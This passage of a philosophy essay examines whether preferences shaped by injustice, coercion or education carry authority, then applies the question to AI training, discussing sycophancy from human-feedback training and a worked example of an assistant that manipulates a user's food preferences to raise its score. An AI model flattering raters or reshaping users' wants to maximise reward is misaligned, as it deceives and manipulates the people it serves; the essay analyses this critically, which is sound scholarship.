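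The harder case is a woman who would choose to be a third wife even if she could have any life she liked. Enoch gave two main reasons for rejecting the view that her preference lacks authority because its content is bad for her. First, if someone used unjust means to replace a person's bad preference with a good one, the new preference would still not seem fully that person's own. Second, almost any preference could be autonomous in some setting. In a society with no custom of female sacrifice, a wife might go hungry for her husband out of pure love. Her choice would be unwise, but it might still be her own.

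He also doubted that anyone could list the objectionable influences without relying on moral judgements. Coercion and manipulation are obvious candidates, but he thought it unlikely that either could be defined in morally neutral terms. A list also wouldn't explain why its items belong together.

Enoch proposed that a preference is less than fully autonomous if an injustice to the person who holds it helped to shape it in the appropriate way. In the fable, nobody wrongs the fox who stops wanting the grapes he can't reach. But suppose the grapes were his by right, and Aesop took them away because he needed a story. If the fox then stopped wanting them, his new preference would be less than fully autonomous. On this view, living by one's commitments is valuable because it makes a person the author of her life, but someone whose oppressors have shaped her commitments is more like their pawn.

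The words "in the appropriate way" are meant to handle cases like this one. A kidnapper locks a man in a room for years with nothing in it but a piano, and the man comes to love playing. He would not have done so without the kidnapping, yet his love of the piano seems entirely his own. Enoch's explanation was that the injustice of the confinement is incidental to how the man came to love the piano. Enoch admitted that he couldn't say exactly which causal connections count.

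He also allowed that a preference is less autonomous the more serious the injustice behind it and the larger the part that injustice played in producing it. A person can sometimes make such a preference her own, perhaps by understanding what injustice did to her and then endorsing the preference anyway. But the endorsement must itself be autonomous. If saying that she endorses the preference were enough, the hungry wife's preference would count as her own.

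On Enoch's view, people normally have a reason to let others live by their own commitments, but that reason is weaker, and may disappear, if injustice shaped the commitment. Suppose somebody lied to the young musician about her talent, so she gave up music and told you to take her violin. Her permission may not have its full force, even if you had nothing to do with the lie.

This doesn't settle whether satisfying such a preference makes a person's life better. Enoch suggested that if preferences are like itches, their history doesn't matter, since an itch gives you a reason to scratch it no matter what caused it. He had more doubts about richer views of preference, but thought a welfare theory based on them would be harder to defend. So someone can accept what he says about consent and still agree with Heathwood that the contented Flowbee owner is better off.

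### Pettigrew's objections

Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher at the University of Bristol, agrees that the history of a preference matters more than its content. But in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?* (2024), he denied that a preference shaped by injustice always loses its authority. He described a gay man in a violently homophobic society who has always preferred to solve his problems alone. The man can't stop police intimidation by himself, so he grudgingly joins a group of activists. Over the years he comes to value working with them, and he would now choose to defeat homophobia with them even if he could do it alone. Oppression shaped his new preference by removing the alternative, but Pettigrew was reluctant to call that preference any less his own.

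In another example, a society believes that men have innate moral wisdom, so nobody criticises boys. Girls get plenty of freedom, but adults correct them when they are cruel or selfish. The women grow up with sound values and the men with rotten ones. The unequal treatment is unjust, but it would be strange to say that the women's kindness has less authority than the men's cruelty.

Pettigrew also argued that Enoch's criterion may be circular. Imagine a society that offers women caring roles and men roles that reward self-interest. Each sex comes to prefer the roles open to it, nobody's altruism or selfishness is extreme, and everyone is satisfied. If the women's preferences have full authority, it is hard to call the society oppressive, since they have what they want. If their preferences lack authority, their satisfaction proves little. But on Enoch's view, we can't tell whether their preferences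 have authority until we know whether the society is oppressive. Pettigrew worried that there might be no fact of the matter.

Enoch can answer the charge of circularity in many cases. He said that the injustice can't consist in the same assault on autonomy that it is supposed to explain, though it may consist in an earlier one. If the society bars women from other jobs or refuses to educate girls, one can object to that without first judging the women's preferences. Circularity is harder to avoid if every job is open to everyone and the only complaint is about how the society shapes what people want. Often the only complaint against an advertisement or a curriculum is also about how it shapes what people want.

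### An ornament, an operation and a child

Pettigrew discusses three more cases in *Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association). In the first, you admire an ornament in a friend's house and she offers it to you. She sincerely wants you to have it, because she always wants other people to have what they want. She became like this because her family punished her whenever she sought something for her own enjoyment. Pettigrew thinks it would be wrong to take the ornament, though less wrong than if she hadn't offered it.

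In the second case, a patient has an illness that will leave her too weak and exhausted to work. An experimental operation might cure her or kill her, and she asks for it. She grew up learning from school lessons, films and political speeches that only productive lives have value. Pettigrew suggests that the surgeon doesn't act well if he operates, because her consent isn't completely effective.

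In the third, Holt has never wanted children but lives in a society that penalises childless people in many ways, and Holt's partner adds to the pressure. Holt gives in and has a child, still not wanting one. Looking after the child every day then changes how Holt sees parenting. Pretend play, which once seemed dull and repetitive, now seems a way to bond. Holt comes to value being a parent, and Pettigrew thinks that if Holt later agrees to have a second child, Holt's consent is fully effective.

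Injustice led to all three preferences, so Pettigrew looks for the difference in how each one formed. The friend developed her altruism to protect herself, because someone who truly has the preferences her family demands will never slip up and be punished. The patient used the only information she had to form a belief about which lives have value, then turned that belief into a preference about her own life. Holt's preference came from paying attention to the thing itself. Pettigrew compares this with Iris Murdoch's example of a woman who thinks her daughter-in-law vulgar, then reflects on her more carefully and comes to find her refreshingly simple.

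He thinks the mechanism matters because of the room it leaves for a person's own agency. Threats of punishment left the friend little room to decide what to care about. The patient may have had room, but she lacked the resources to use it, such as other ways of thinking about a life without work. Pressure forced Holt to spend time with a child, but Holt could still decide what to make of the experience.

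Enoch could accept much of this. Holt resembles the prisoner with the piano, since an injustice introduced each of them to something they came to value for itself. Pettigrew's proposal may therefore be a way of spelling out Enoch's vague phrase "in the appropriate way". It deals better with the activist, because the oppression was hardly incidental to his love of collective action.

But attention is a less reliable sign than Pettigrew's example suggests. Holt can't give the child back, and a person who is stuck with something has a motive to like it, as the fox had a motive to dislike the grapes. Holt's new view still has some support, because Holt can point to features of pretend play that anyone might notice and that have nothing to do with being stuck. But a member of a religious sect may study its doctrines closely for ten hours a day, with nobody to suggest another reading. He has paid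 more attention than Holt has, but he has few of the resources that Pettigrew thinks agency needs. So attention seems to help only if the person could have ended up unimpressed.

Holt's consent to a second child also doesn't justify the pressure that led to the first. Holt's partner can't say, "You wanted to be a parent, so I was right to insist," because Holt didn't yet want to be a parent when the partner insisted. Whether Holt's later approval could justify the pressure is a separate question.

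### An advertisement and a school lesson

On Enoch's criterion, the posters of galloping horses reduce the authority of a preference only if they wronged the people who saw them, and a truthful poster in a public street doesn't seem to wrong anyone. Pettigrew's account leads to the same conclusion. Nobody punished residents for preferring the park, and they could walk round the site, read what the park's backers had to say and decide that racing was dull. So the 250 converts' preferences appear to keep their full authority, and a condition on how preferences were formed gives the council no reason to set them aside.

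The circularity argument still applies to the 250, because it doesn't depend on any flaw in their preferences. If one of them owned a field beside the site and agreed to let the builders use it, her consent would be valid. But her wish for a track would still not have been a reason to run the campaign that produced it. A preference can have full authority over what others may do to the person who has it without justifying whatever produced it.

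Other advertisements do worse. Suppose employers unjustly dismiss people who go grey, and a company sells hair dye with pictures of lonely grey-haired men. If a clerk dyes his hair only to keep his job, his preference hasn't adapted. If he comes to find grey hair shameful, and would dye his own even if his job were safe, injustice has helped to shape what he wants. On Enoch's view, it doesn't matter that the dye company never dismissed anyone. On Pettigrew's view, the threat of dismissal left the clerk little room to resist, and the advertisements gave him nothing to help him do so.

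A poetry lesson may pass easily. The pupils read a poem slowly, the teacher points out things they had missed, and a boy who still finds it dull can say so, much as in Murdoch's example. If the teacher canes boys who find the poem dull, and some of them learn to love poetry to protect themselves, their love resembles the friend's altruism. A school can also leave pupils free to disagree but without the information or other views they would need to do so, which was the patient's situation. The students in the Chinese textbook study were better off because they also had the internet.

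Small children are a problem for any demand that people have room to make up their own minds. The father who insists that his daughter share her toys leaves her very little room, and she can't yet compare moral outlooks. Yet her later generosity seems as authoritative as anyone's. Pettigrew can reply that his account covers only preferences people form under unjust pressure, and that the father's pressure isn't unjust. But then his account, like Enoch's, depends on knowing which pressures are unjust, and he hasn't shown how to tell without first deciding which preferences to trust. If he dropped the condition of injustice and relied on the mechanism alone, most people's honesty would have the same defect as the friend's altruism.

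A school can partly make up for this by widening its pupils' choices as they grow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* notes that some philosophers regard autonomy as the core goal of liberal education. A convent school that teaches seven-year-olds to pray and teaches fifteen-year-olds the best arguments against prayer gives its graduates' faith more authority than one that never teaches those arguments.

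### Does discounting a preference insult the person?

Few people would like to hear that their deepest commitments aren't fully their own. The hungry wife has already had less than her share of food, and a philosopher who discounts her opinions treats her unfairly again. Some writers prefer undemanding accounts of autonomy because they fear that if we class many people as lacking autonomy, we will respect fewer people.

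Enoch replied that he wasn't questioning anyone's agency or responsibility. The wife understands what she is doing and can defend it, and the fault lies in her circumstances and in whoever brought them about. If only one employer in a town will hire women, saying that a woman who works there had little choice doesn't insult her. Enoch added that a person can find out whether a preference is autonomous without announcing it. That is fair for a philosopher, but an official who acts on such a finding will usually have to explain why, and then the wife will hear it.

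His more important answer is that reduced authority doesn't by itself license interference. It removes or weakens one reason against interfering, but anyone who wants to interfere still needs a reason to do so and must overcome the remaining reasons against it. Interventions often fail or do damage. It is hard to know whether a particular woman's preference has adapted or she is choosing the best of her bad options, and an investigation intrusive enough to find out might itself be wrong. Above all, her sovereignty is still at stake, because the choice is hers even if injustice shaped it, and overruling it denies her the final say.

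This answer is only partly reassuring. Suppose two women make the same dangerous choice, but injustice shaped only the first woman's preference. On Enoch's view, an official may need a weaker reason to stop the first woman than the second, so the woman who has already suffered an injustice gets less protection from interference. Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, argues that accounts which make autonomy depend on the absence of oppression have perverse results when autonomy is supposed to limit paternalism. Enoch, who calls his own conclusion dangerous, can point to the woman's sovereignty, but he left the question of how much weight it carries to a later article.

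Discounting a preference carries less risk of paternalism when it restrains the people who stand to gain from that preference. In the ornament case, the question was whether the guest could take the gift, and a guest who politely leaves it on the shelf doesn't force his friend to do anything. Similarly, a husband who refuses to eat his wife's share denies himself the food, and a council that declines to cite a preference in its own defence doesn't order anyone to give it up. Discounting becomes paternalistic when someone uses it to overrule the person who has the preference.

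If the surgeon refuses to operate, he avoids taking advantage of defective consent, but he also leaves a sick woman without the treatment she asked for. On Pettigrew's diagnosis, though, she lacked access to other ways of thinking about a life without work. So the surgeon could introduce her to people who have her illness, no longer work and are glad to be alive, and then ask her again. If she still wants the operation, he will have a better reason to go ahead than when she first signed the form.

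## Does approval count when the policy itself produced it?

The surgeon can ask his patient before he operates, but governments and parents often act first and later cite the approval of the people they acted on. Approval seems a better justification than a want. A resident may want the racetrack and still think the council was wrong to build it, perhaps because it had promised the site to a hospital. If she approves of the decision, she has judged what the council did, and the council seems entitled to cite her judgment. But schools and campaigns can produce approval as well as wants. The students who used China's new politics textbooks trusted officials more than they otherwise would have, and it would be odd for the officials to cite that trust as evidence that they deserve it.

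### What a state owes the people it coerces

Bernard Williams addressed this problem in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), a posthumous collection of his work on politics. He argued that the first political question is how to secure order, safety and the conditions for cooperation. A state that keeps order by terrorising people has only replaced one danger with another, so a legitimate state must also offer each of its subjects a justification of its power. Williams called this requirement the *basic legitimation demand*.

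Williams thought the demand follows from what states claim. A bandit who takes a farmer's grain needn't claim that the farmer would be wrong to fight back. A tax collector tells the farmer that resistance is wrong, and so owes him an explanation of how the government differs from the bandit. The number of soldiers it has isn't an adequate explanation. In ancient Sparta, by contrast, the citizens openly regarded the Helots, a people they had enslaved, as enemies, and at one period officials renewed a declaration of war against them on taking office. The Spartans claimed no authority over the Helots, so this particular demand didn't arise, though he thought such slavery surely violates rights.

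The justification doesn't have to win over everyone, since anarchists and bandits may reject whatever a government tells them. Hall (2015), in *Bernard Williams and the Basic Legitimation Demand*, defends Williams against critics who took him to require universal agreement. On Hall's reading, the justification need only make sense to a substantial number of subjects as an acceptable way of keeping order among people who disagree. They can accept it and still think that their taxes are unfair or that the latest war was indefensible. Hall adds that a state gets its legitimacy from its subjects' acceptance of its authority, not from conforming to moral principles philosophers have worked out in advance.

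If that is right, it matters why people accept a justification, because otherwise a government could make itself legitimate by making people accept one. Williams therefore added his *critical theory principle*, which says that people's acceptance of a justification doesn't count if the coercive power it is meant to justify produced that acceptance. A king can't base his right to rule on loyalty that his soldiers have beaten into people, just as the shoe company can't justify its advertising by the desire for new shoes that the advertising created. Williams thought the principle was sound, but he admitted that it is hard to decide what counts as "produced by" coercive power.

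### Would people still accept it if they knew why they do?

Williams had worked out the idea at more length a few years earlier in *Truthfulness, Liberalism, Critique*, a chapter of his book *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002). He discussed societies in which one group has more power than another and both believe a story that makes this seem right. If the weaker group believes the story basically because of the stronger group's power, its belief doesn't make the arrangement legitimate, and the arrangement is to that extent unjust. The weaker group needn't be enthusiastic, and its members may grumble a good deal while still bringing up their children to accept their place.

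Williams gave the example of people who used to defend inequality by saying that the working classes had fewer goods but wouldn't have appreciated finer ones, so rich and poor were equally satisfied. He replied that the same principle applies to this lack of appreciation. If workers didn't miss the opera because their employers had made sure they never heard any, their contentment doesn't excuse the employers.

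A natural objection is that a belief can be true whatever caused it, as when a dictator's schools teach that the earth is round. Williams accepted this, but he also doubted that anyone could separate persuasion from power. Pupils often go to school because they have to, and a good teacher replaces that compulsion with other forms of influence. He called much successful education "a benign form of seduction". For similar reasons he rejected the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's proposal to judge beliefs by whether people could accept them in a discussion free of improper power. Williams didn't think we could say in general, before any such discussion, which kinds of power are improper.

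His own test is whether people would give up a belief if they properly understood how they came to hold it. The result depends on what else they believe at the time. If they judge the history of their belief by everything they now think, almost any belief will pass. If an outsider judges it by entirely different standards, the test adds nothing to his criticism. Williams therefore imagined people who start from their present beliefs and criticise them one step at a time. Suppose the tenants in a remote valley have always learned at school that the landowners should govern because they are wiser. The tenants might reason like this:

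1. They begin by believing that the division of power in the valley is basically just.
2. They notice that they believe this only because the landowners, or teachers from landowning families, taught it to them.
3. They notice that the teachers' authority comes from the same system, so the teachers are well placed to vouch for its justice only if it is just.
4. They see that there are good explanations of why the teachers believe in their own authority, and that these explanations would hold even if the system were unjust.

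The teachers' word now gives the tenants no reason to think the valley is just. Williams expected them to go beyond doubt. They always knew that the landowners were better off, and without the story about wisdom this becomes the most obvious fact about the valley. The more the landowners resist the tenants' questions, the more the lessons look like a method of control. Williams concluded that such an arrangement was already unjust when everyone accepted it.

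That conclusion goes a little further than the four steps support. A bad argument for the landowners' rule doesn't rule out a good one, such as that only the landowners know how to maintain the dams. But people who hold power over others owe them a justification, so the tenants may reasonably treat the arrangement as unjust until somebody gives a better argument for it.

Lessons in mathematics usually pass the test, even if the pupils attended them unwillingly. Williams pointed out that there is no obvious reason to teach mathematics unless there is a good chance that it is true. The lessons also suggest ways to check what they teach. A tenant who doubts what his teacher told him about right-angled triangles can test it with a length of rope, but his lessons gave him no way to check whether landowners are wise.

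The test still requires evidence about causes. The tenants' belief benefits the landowners, but that alone doesn't show that the landowners' power produced it. The tenants might have got it from a religion older than the estates. Williams warned that critics who infer the cause from the benefit are assuming what they need to prove.

Korsgaard's question of whether a motive would survive the truth about its origin had a similar purpose. But her servant's humility would survive, because he was too humble to resent learning why his employer had taught it to him. The tenants have a better chance of noticing a problem, because they ask what makes their teachers reliable instead of consulting their feelings about them. Still, a thorough enough upbringing could keep anyone from asking that question, as in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. Williams thought a version of his principle would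 condemn that society too, but its citizens have hardly any beliefs about justice to re-examine.

### Loyalty at someone else's expense

Williams wanted a theory of politics that didn't start from morality. He based it on the difference between ruling people and merely dominating them, and he intended the critical theory principle to expose domination that nobody had noticed. Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, argues that the principle instead picks out people who have formed a belief circularly, by trusting a government's account of itself for no independent reason. People can have this defect in their knowledge without anybody dominating them.

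Aytac describes a ruler who discriminates against one group, the outsiders. The rest of the population, the insiders, come to see themselves as a people with the ruler as one of their own, and they accept his rule out of loyalty. Experiments in social psychology make this plausible, since people favour their own group even when they have been divided on trivial grounds. The insiders wouldn't accept the ruler if he hadn't used coercive power, so under Williams's principle their acceptance doesn't count. But he used that power against the outsiders, not the insiders. Aytac compares the insiders with a woman who becomes careless about walking home at night after hearing that the police have arrested a violent man. The arrest has affected her judgement, but the police haven't coerced her.

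One could answer that the ruler has harmed the insiders too, by depriving them of the ability to judge him fairly. Aytac replies that the ruler probably shares their bias, so it gives him no advantage over them, whereas a censor knows what he is hiding. Aytac's solution is to add the condition that acceptance fails to count only if the power that produced it was also power, direct or indirect, over the people who accept. This would still exclude approval that a government obtained by indoctrinating pupils in compulsory schools or censoring the news.

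The objection is a good one against Williams's theory of domination, since the loyal insiders may be deluded, but it is a stretch to call them victims. Yet the revised principle has an ugly result, because a ruler could win acceptance that counts by persecuting a minority. Aytac can say that persecution makes the state unjust, but that this is separate from whether the insiders have accepted it. Even so, the ruler can't justify his power by pointing to loyalty that he used it to create. The circularity argument applies whether he coerced the insiders, the outsiders or nobody.

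### Boyle's Law and the loyal citizen

Newey (2019), in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loops*, was more sceptical. He defined a *power loop* as a situation in which an authority's attempt to justify its power to its subjects is itself an exercise of that power. A minister who explains on state television why the government deserves obedience is in a power loop if citizens can reasonably wonder whether they believe him only because the state controls television. Newey thought such justifications raise again the question they were meant to settle, though he didn't think they all fail.

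Newey doubted that Williams's principle could separate good justifications from bad ones. He understood it as a test of whether people would accept a government if force and propaganda had played no part. Suppose a woman accepts her government because of what she learned at school. If we imagine her life without those lessons, in some versions she rejects the government, and in others she accepts it anyway, perhaps because her grandmother talked her into it. Newey saw no clear way to decide which version to use. He also worried that the test would reject too much. Schools may have to force pupils to learn Boyle's Law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, but that doesn't make the law doubtful.

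The test in *Truth and Truthfulness* is whether people would still hold a belief if they understood how they came to hold it. The woman's belief in Boyle's Law passes, because learning how she came to believe it gives her no reason to stop. Without school she might never have heard of the law, but the test doesn't concern what she would believe if her history had been different.

Newey's other worry, which is harder to answer, is that people usually take a political side first and decide afterwards whether others have freely accepted a regime. A loyal citizen will say that she learned to respect the constitution from people who understood it, while a rebel will say that they drilled her. Each believes that a proper understanding of her schooling would support their own view, so the test isn't a neutral way to settle their disagreement. Williams might not have minded, since he conceded that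 people always reflect from some set of beliefs. His four steps at least give the loyalist and the rebel specific things to argue about, such as who appoints the teachers and what happens to a pupil who disagrees.

### A just state that teaches justice

Every lasting state teaches children something about how it works, and a just one will presumably teach them to value justice. Imagine a country with fair courts and free elections, where schools teach that everyone counts equally. By the age of eighteen, 90 per cent of pupils approve of the constitution, and most of them wouldn't if their schools had taught something else. The schools are compulsory, so the state used coercion to help produce this approval. If that disqualified their approval, no just state could educate its citizens and also have approval that counts.

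The problem with the tenants' belief in the landowners was that it came *only* from their teachers. A graduate of the fair country may have other reasons for her approval. Her neighbour sued the mayor last year and won, voters have twice removed a government she disliked, and she reads foreign newspapers that criticise the constitution. When she works through the four steps, she will agree that her teachers had an interest in her loyalty, but she no longer depends on their word. If all she can say is that her teacher told her so, her approval shouldn't count, even though her state is just, because a pupil in a tyranny could sincerely say the same.

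The graduate's answer also relies on standards she learned at school. She thinks it matters that her neighbour beat the mayor in court because she learned that mayors and neighbours are equals. Someone who grew up in the valley might be scandalised by the same story. The graduate can give a reason for her standard, for instance that a mayor whom nobody can sue will sooner or later take someone's house. This reason could persuade the valley's tenants, since they have houses too. But she can't show that every one of her standards would appeal to someone with a different upbringing.

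Her government can defend its civics lessons by citing the fair courts and the reasons for having them. Adding that 90 per cent of its pupils now agree does not strengthen that defence. Widespread approval helps a government because people who approve of the laws tend to obey them without being watched. A tyrant's government benefits in the same way, so approval of this kind is better evidence that a state is stable than that it is just.

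### Two sincere converts

A person can also come to approve of something done to them against their will. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls imagined two people of sound mind who hold different religious or philosophical beliefs. Someone forces both through a psychological process that converts each to the other's view, and in time each accepts the new belief conscientiously. Rawls held that we would still not be permitted to do this to them.

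Rawls allowed interfering with people for their own good when their reason or will has evidently failed. We must then act on what we know of the person's lasting aims or, if we know little about them, provide things that people want whatever else they want. We should also be able to argue that the person will accept our decision once they can think clearly. But Rawls denied that later acceptance is enough by itself. If it were, it would be justifiable to attack someone's convictions by any means, provided that the victim would eventually consent.

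Suppose a process turns a Catholic into a Baptist and a Baptist into a Catholic, and both are now grateful. Whoever ran the process could convert them back and receive the same thanks. So their gratitude gives no reason to prefer either set of beliefs, or to prefer converting them over leaving them alone.

Rawls's verdict also has a reason besides symmetry. Suppose someone converts only the Catholic, and the Baptists happen to be right. Rawls would still forbid this conversion, because the Catholic's reason and will were working properly. The process wrongs him by overriding his own judgement, and his later approval doesn't change the fact that he was capable of deciding for himself.

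In *Foundations of Liberal Equality* (1990), the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that nothing can improve someone's life if that person never comes to see any value in it. If officials force a man to pray and he always thinks prayer is pointless, they haven't made his life better, even if prayer is valuable. The officials might then change his mind as well, much as Zinke's utilitarian would first remove Ann's wish to keep her ambitions. But Dworkin required endorsement to be genuine, so the man's approval doesn't count if the officials obtained it by means that weaken his ability to think critically about the change. Dworkin thought that threats of punishment have this effect, even when the person they convert ends up sincere.

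This condition explains what is wrong with brainwashing, but it doesn't rule out every objectionable conversion. Suppose a government makes all adults attend weekly seminars on religion, with excellent speakers on every side. Some believers lose their faith, think more clearly than before and are glad they went. Dworkin's condition seems to allow their approval to count. But the government still needs a justification for ordering adults to attend, and it couldn't have cited this approval before the seminars began.

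### Thanks for learning to read

A father makes his six-year-old daughter practise reading while she cries to go outside. Twenty years later she thanks him, and most people would think her thanks count in his favour. In his essay *Paternalism* (1972), the philosopher Gerald Dworkin described parents' restrictions as a wager that the child will later recognise their wisdom. But a parent can rig this wager. If the father could give his daughter a pill that made her grateful for everything he had ever done, he would be certain to win, but her gratitude wouldn't show that any of it had been good for her.

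The child who learns to read differs from the converts in at least two ways. At six she can't yet judge whether literacy is worth the effort, so her father isn't overriding a considered decision. Reading also makes her better able to criticise him, since she can later pick up a book that condemns strict parents. But these differences don't settle whether her later approval counts. A child in a convent school can't judge religion at six either, and may grow up to be a sharp, independent thinker who is grateful for her faith. Many people would still hesitate to say that her gratitude justified teaching her to believe.

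One test is how the same person would have felt if nobody had interfered. Adults who never learned to read often wish that someone had taught them, and some enrol in evening classes at sixty. So the daughter would have had grounds for complaint if her father had let her play outside all year. But the Catholic whom nobody converts doesn't wish that someone had made him a Baptist. People value literacy whether or not they were taught to read, while the convert approves of his conversion only because it happened.

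Even this comparison can mislead. In a village where no woman reads, a girl who never goes to school may feel no loss, but her lack of regret is as much a product of her upbringing as the other woman's gratitude is of hers. We therefore need reasons that don't depend on either upbringing. The danger of misreading a medicine label is one such reason for teaching a girl to read. It is much harder to find one for turning a Catholic into a Baptist, which is why the convent school's case is so difficult.

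Attachment to what a decision produced can make gratitude for it reasonable without showing that the decision was right. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009) examined the reasoning "I'll be glad I did it" using a case of Parfit's. A fourteen-year-old girl has a son, though if she had waited she could have had a different child and given that child a better start in life. She is glad she had him. Harman argued that her gladness makes sense because she loves this particular boy, but that it doesn't show she was right not to wait. The same may be true of Holt's approval of parenthood, and of a convert's gratitude if his wife and all his friends now belong to the new church.

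Gratitude counts for more when it matches what the person wanted beforehand. Suppose a man has often said when sober that he wants to stop drinking. One night his family take him to a clinic while he shouts at them, and a year later he thanks them. The case for taking him there already existed, and his thanks confirm that his family had understood his lasting aims, which is what Rawls asked of people who interfere with someone whose will has failed.

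The daughter's thanks are likewise evidence that her reading lessons did her good, since she knows better than anyone what reading has added to her life. Her thanks may also release her father from blame. If he used to shout at her over her spelling, only she can forgive him, and she can do so while still thinking he shouldn't have shouted.

### Rawls on wants that institutions have shaped

Rawls thought whole societies face the parents' problem. In *A Theory of Justice* he wrote that an economic system shapes the wants people will have in future and the kind of people they hope to be, as well as satisfying the wants they already have. He added that economists as different as Karl Marx and Alfred Marshall had stressed this, and Knight's essays make the same point.

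Rawls therefore looked for principles of justice that don't depend on existing wants. He asked what people would agree to if they didn't know their own class, talents, religion or particular aims. In this *original position*, they would know only that they want *primary goods*, such as liberties, opportunities and income, which he thought were useful whatever else a person wanted. Someone who wants to be ruled by landowners can't appeal to that want in the original position, because he doesn't know he has it. So the landowners gain nothing there by having taught it to him.

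Critics reply that Rawls's starting points are also taught. A monk, for example, may have no use for a larger income, and the idea that class and religion should make no difference to what people are owed would have puzzled much of humanity for most of history. Williams similarly argued that the liberal conception of the person is a product of the same historical forces that have made a liberal state the only kind modern people can accept. Liberals can use that conception to defend particular features of a liberal state, but they can't treat it as an independent foundation for the whole. Rawls himself said in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that his theory draws on ideas implicit in the public culture of a democratic society, and such a society teaches those ideas to its children.

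This doesn't show that the ideas are wrong. Rawls thought that teachers in a just society would pass them on by giving reasons as far as their pupils could follow them, and wouldn't instil obedience to rules that served the teachers' own interests. Pupils would later be able to see for themselves why the principles were justified. In effect, he expected citizens to keep their sense of justice after learning where it really came from. They would probably keep some of it. Williams thought that justifications for disadvantaging people by race are all false or irrelevant by everyone's standards, and that it is easy to explain why dominant groups accepted them. A citizen who learns that her school taught her to reject such claims has no reason to accept them.

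Rawls's principles are also independent of existing wants in the way that matters for most policies. A council choosing between a park and a racetrack can appeal to equal liberty without relying on wants that either campaign produced. Defending a liberal constitution as a whole is harder, because the constitution has helped to spread the ideas of freedom and equality that its defenders appeal to. To persuade a tenant from the valley, they would need to give him reasons he can recognise, and the agreement of people brought up under the constitution wouldn't be one.

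## Is an AI system justified by giving people what they say they want?

Defenders of a liberal constitution can't persuade a tenant from the valley by citing the agreement of people who grew up under it. A company that sells an AI assistant has a similar problem when it cites the satisfaction of people who have talked to the assistant every day for years. Its customers may sincerely say they get what they want, but the assistant may have changed what they want, and the company may have trained it in a way that rewarded it for doing so.

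### How ratings become a target

Developers first train a language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, to continue text. Many then use *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which raters compare two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. A second program, the reward model, learns from these choices to predict how people would rate a new answer. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings.

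Developers need an assumption about how raters choose in order to turn choices into scores. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the most common one, Boltzmann rationality. It assumes that the probability that a rater picks an answer is proportional to exp(βU), where U is the answer's value to her and β measures how reliably she picks what she values more. She picks at random if β is 0, and if β is 1, an answer worth one point more than its rival wins about 73 per cent of comparisons. Developers infer scores from the choices, so with β set to 1, an answer that wins about 73 per cent of the time scores one point higher than its rival, whether raters picked it because it was accurate or because it flattered them.

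Flattery wins ratings. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, cite research on *sycophancy*, the tendency of models trained for approval to agree with users who need correcting. They add that raters without expertise tend to judge an answer by its fluency, confidence and length, so training rewards answers that merely sound right. But a flattered rater may not want anything new. He wanted a good answer and wrongly believes he got one, so we can deal with his case by asking what he would prefer if he were well informed. The harder case is a system that can raise its score by changing what people want.

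### Translation, jazz and ambient music

Suppose a man uses a translation program to write to his landlord in Polish. He wanted to write the letter before he opened the program, and using it doesn't change that desire, so the program's maker can cite the desire to justify the program without circular reasoning.

Suppose a music service happens to play a lot of jazz in November, and a listener who used to prefer folk comes to love jazz. The service has changed her taste, but only as a side effect. She would have listened to folk for just as long, so the change did not raise the service's score.

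Suppose instead that developers train the service to maximise the hours people spend listening, and that fans of ambient music leave it on all day while fans of opera switch off after an act. Recommendations that turn opera fans into ambient fans will raise the score, so training will favour them. This can happen without any engineer planning it or anyone lying to the opera fans. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) argue that recommender systems trained on clicks over a long period can have this kind of incentive, because changes in users' tastes also affect the score.

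The circularity argument applies to the love of both jazz and ambient music, since neither taste would exist without the service. But satisfaction is weaker evidence of benefit for the ambient fans than for the jazz fans. Training favoured the ambient fans' new taste because it was easy to satisfy, and it would have favoured whale song if fans of whale song had listened for longer. Knight suspected that firms make whichever changes to people's wants are cheapest, and a company that trains a system in this way may make such changes without knowing it.

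### Alice and her assistant

Carroll and colleagues built a formal model of these cases by extending the *Markov decision process*. In this standard model, a system repeatedly chooses an action *a* in a situation *s*, the situation changes to *s′*, and a reward function R(s, a, s′) scores the step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total score.

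The standard model keeps the reward function R fixed. In a *dynamic reward* Markov decision process, the score for each step also depends on θ, the person's state of mind, so it becomes R(s, a, s′; θ). The same step may score differently under different states of mind, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the situation. If no single policy scores best under every θ the person could come to have, the mathematics doesn't determine what the system should do, and somebody has to decide which θ's scores to use.

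In Carroll and colleagues' main example, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to ignore those instructions and help her order fast food. Suppose the assistant's developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and that soothing her worries about health produced more satisfaction than continually encouraging her to eat well. The assistant therefore soothes her. Alice comes to eat badly routinely, feels no guilt about it and endorses the assistant's influence. Her earlier self might have been horrified and called that influence manipulation.

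The table uses invented numbers to show how Alice would score each kind of week, first in her original worried state and then after the assistant has soothed her.

| | Encouraged to eat well | Soothed, eating fast food | No assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried Alice | 4 | −10 | 2 |
| Soothed Alice | −2 | 8 | 0 |

Assume that one week of soothing changes her for good, and that she would otherwise stay worried. If we score each week by her state of mind that week, encouragement totals 40 over ten weeks. Soothing scores −10 in the first week, while she is still worried, and 8 in each of the other nine, for a total of 62. A system trained on these scores will soothe her.

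### Eight ways of scoring the same ten weeks

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of what it would mean for a system to be *aligned* with a person, that is, to act as she would want in a broad sense. The notions differ mainly in whose scores they count. Applied to the invented numbers, they give these verdicts:

| Notion of alignment | Whose scores count | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Alice as she is in each week | Soothe, 62 to 40 |
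| Final reward | Alice as she ends up | Soothe, 80 to 40 |
| Initial reward | Alice as she was at the start | Encourage, 40 to −100 |
| Natural shifts reward | Alice as she would have been in each week without the assistant | Encourage, 40 to −100 |
| Constrained real-time reward | Alice as she is in each week, but the assistant may not alter how her state of mind develops | Encourage, since soothing is forbidden |
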